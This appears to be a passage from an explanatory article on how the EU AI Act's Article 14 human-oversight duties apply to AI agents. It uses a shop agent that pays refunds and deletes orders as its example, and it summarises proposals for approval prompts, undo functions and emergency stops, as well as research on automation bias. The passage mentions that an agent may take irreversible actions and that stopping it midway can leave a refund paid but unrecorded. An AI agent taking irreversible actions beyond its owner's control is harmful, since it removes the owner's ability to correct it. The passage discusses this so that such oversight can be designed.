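Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that issues refunds, sends newsletters and deletes old orders would normally not be high-risk. If the owner also used the agent to rank applicants for a job in the shop, Article 14 would probably apply to it.

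The duties haven't taken effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers what Article 14 would mean for an agent that takes irreversible actions. It calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where technically feasible, and automation limits that the deploying organisation can adjust. It also proposes that software track which steps depend on each other, so that an agent waiting for one approval can continue with unrelated work. The shop's agent could go on answering complaints while a mass email waited for the owner's approval, which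 would give the owner one less reason to approve it in a hurry.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, warning that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. It also warns that close oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. The requirement to halt in a safe state is especially hard to meet, since an agent stopped mid-task may leave a refund paid but unrecorded.

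The duty concerning automation bias may be the hardest to fulfil. A provider can easily warn users that the system makes mistakes, but when Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the automatic checks could be wrong, they still missed most of the silent defects. A provider would learn more from a test with planted errors, like the one Anthropic ran on its paid testers.
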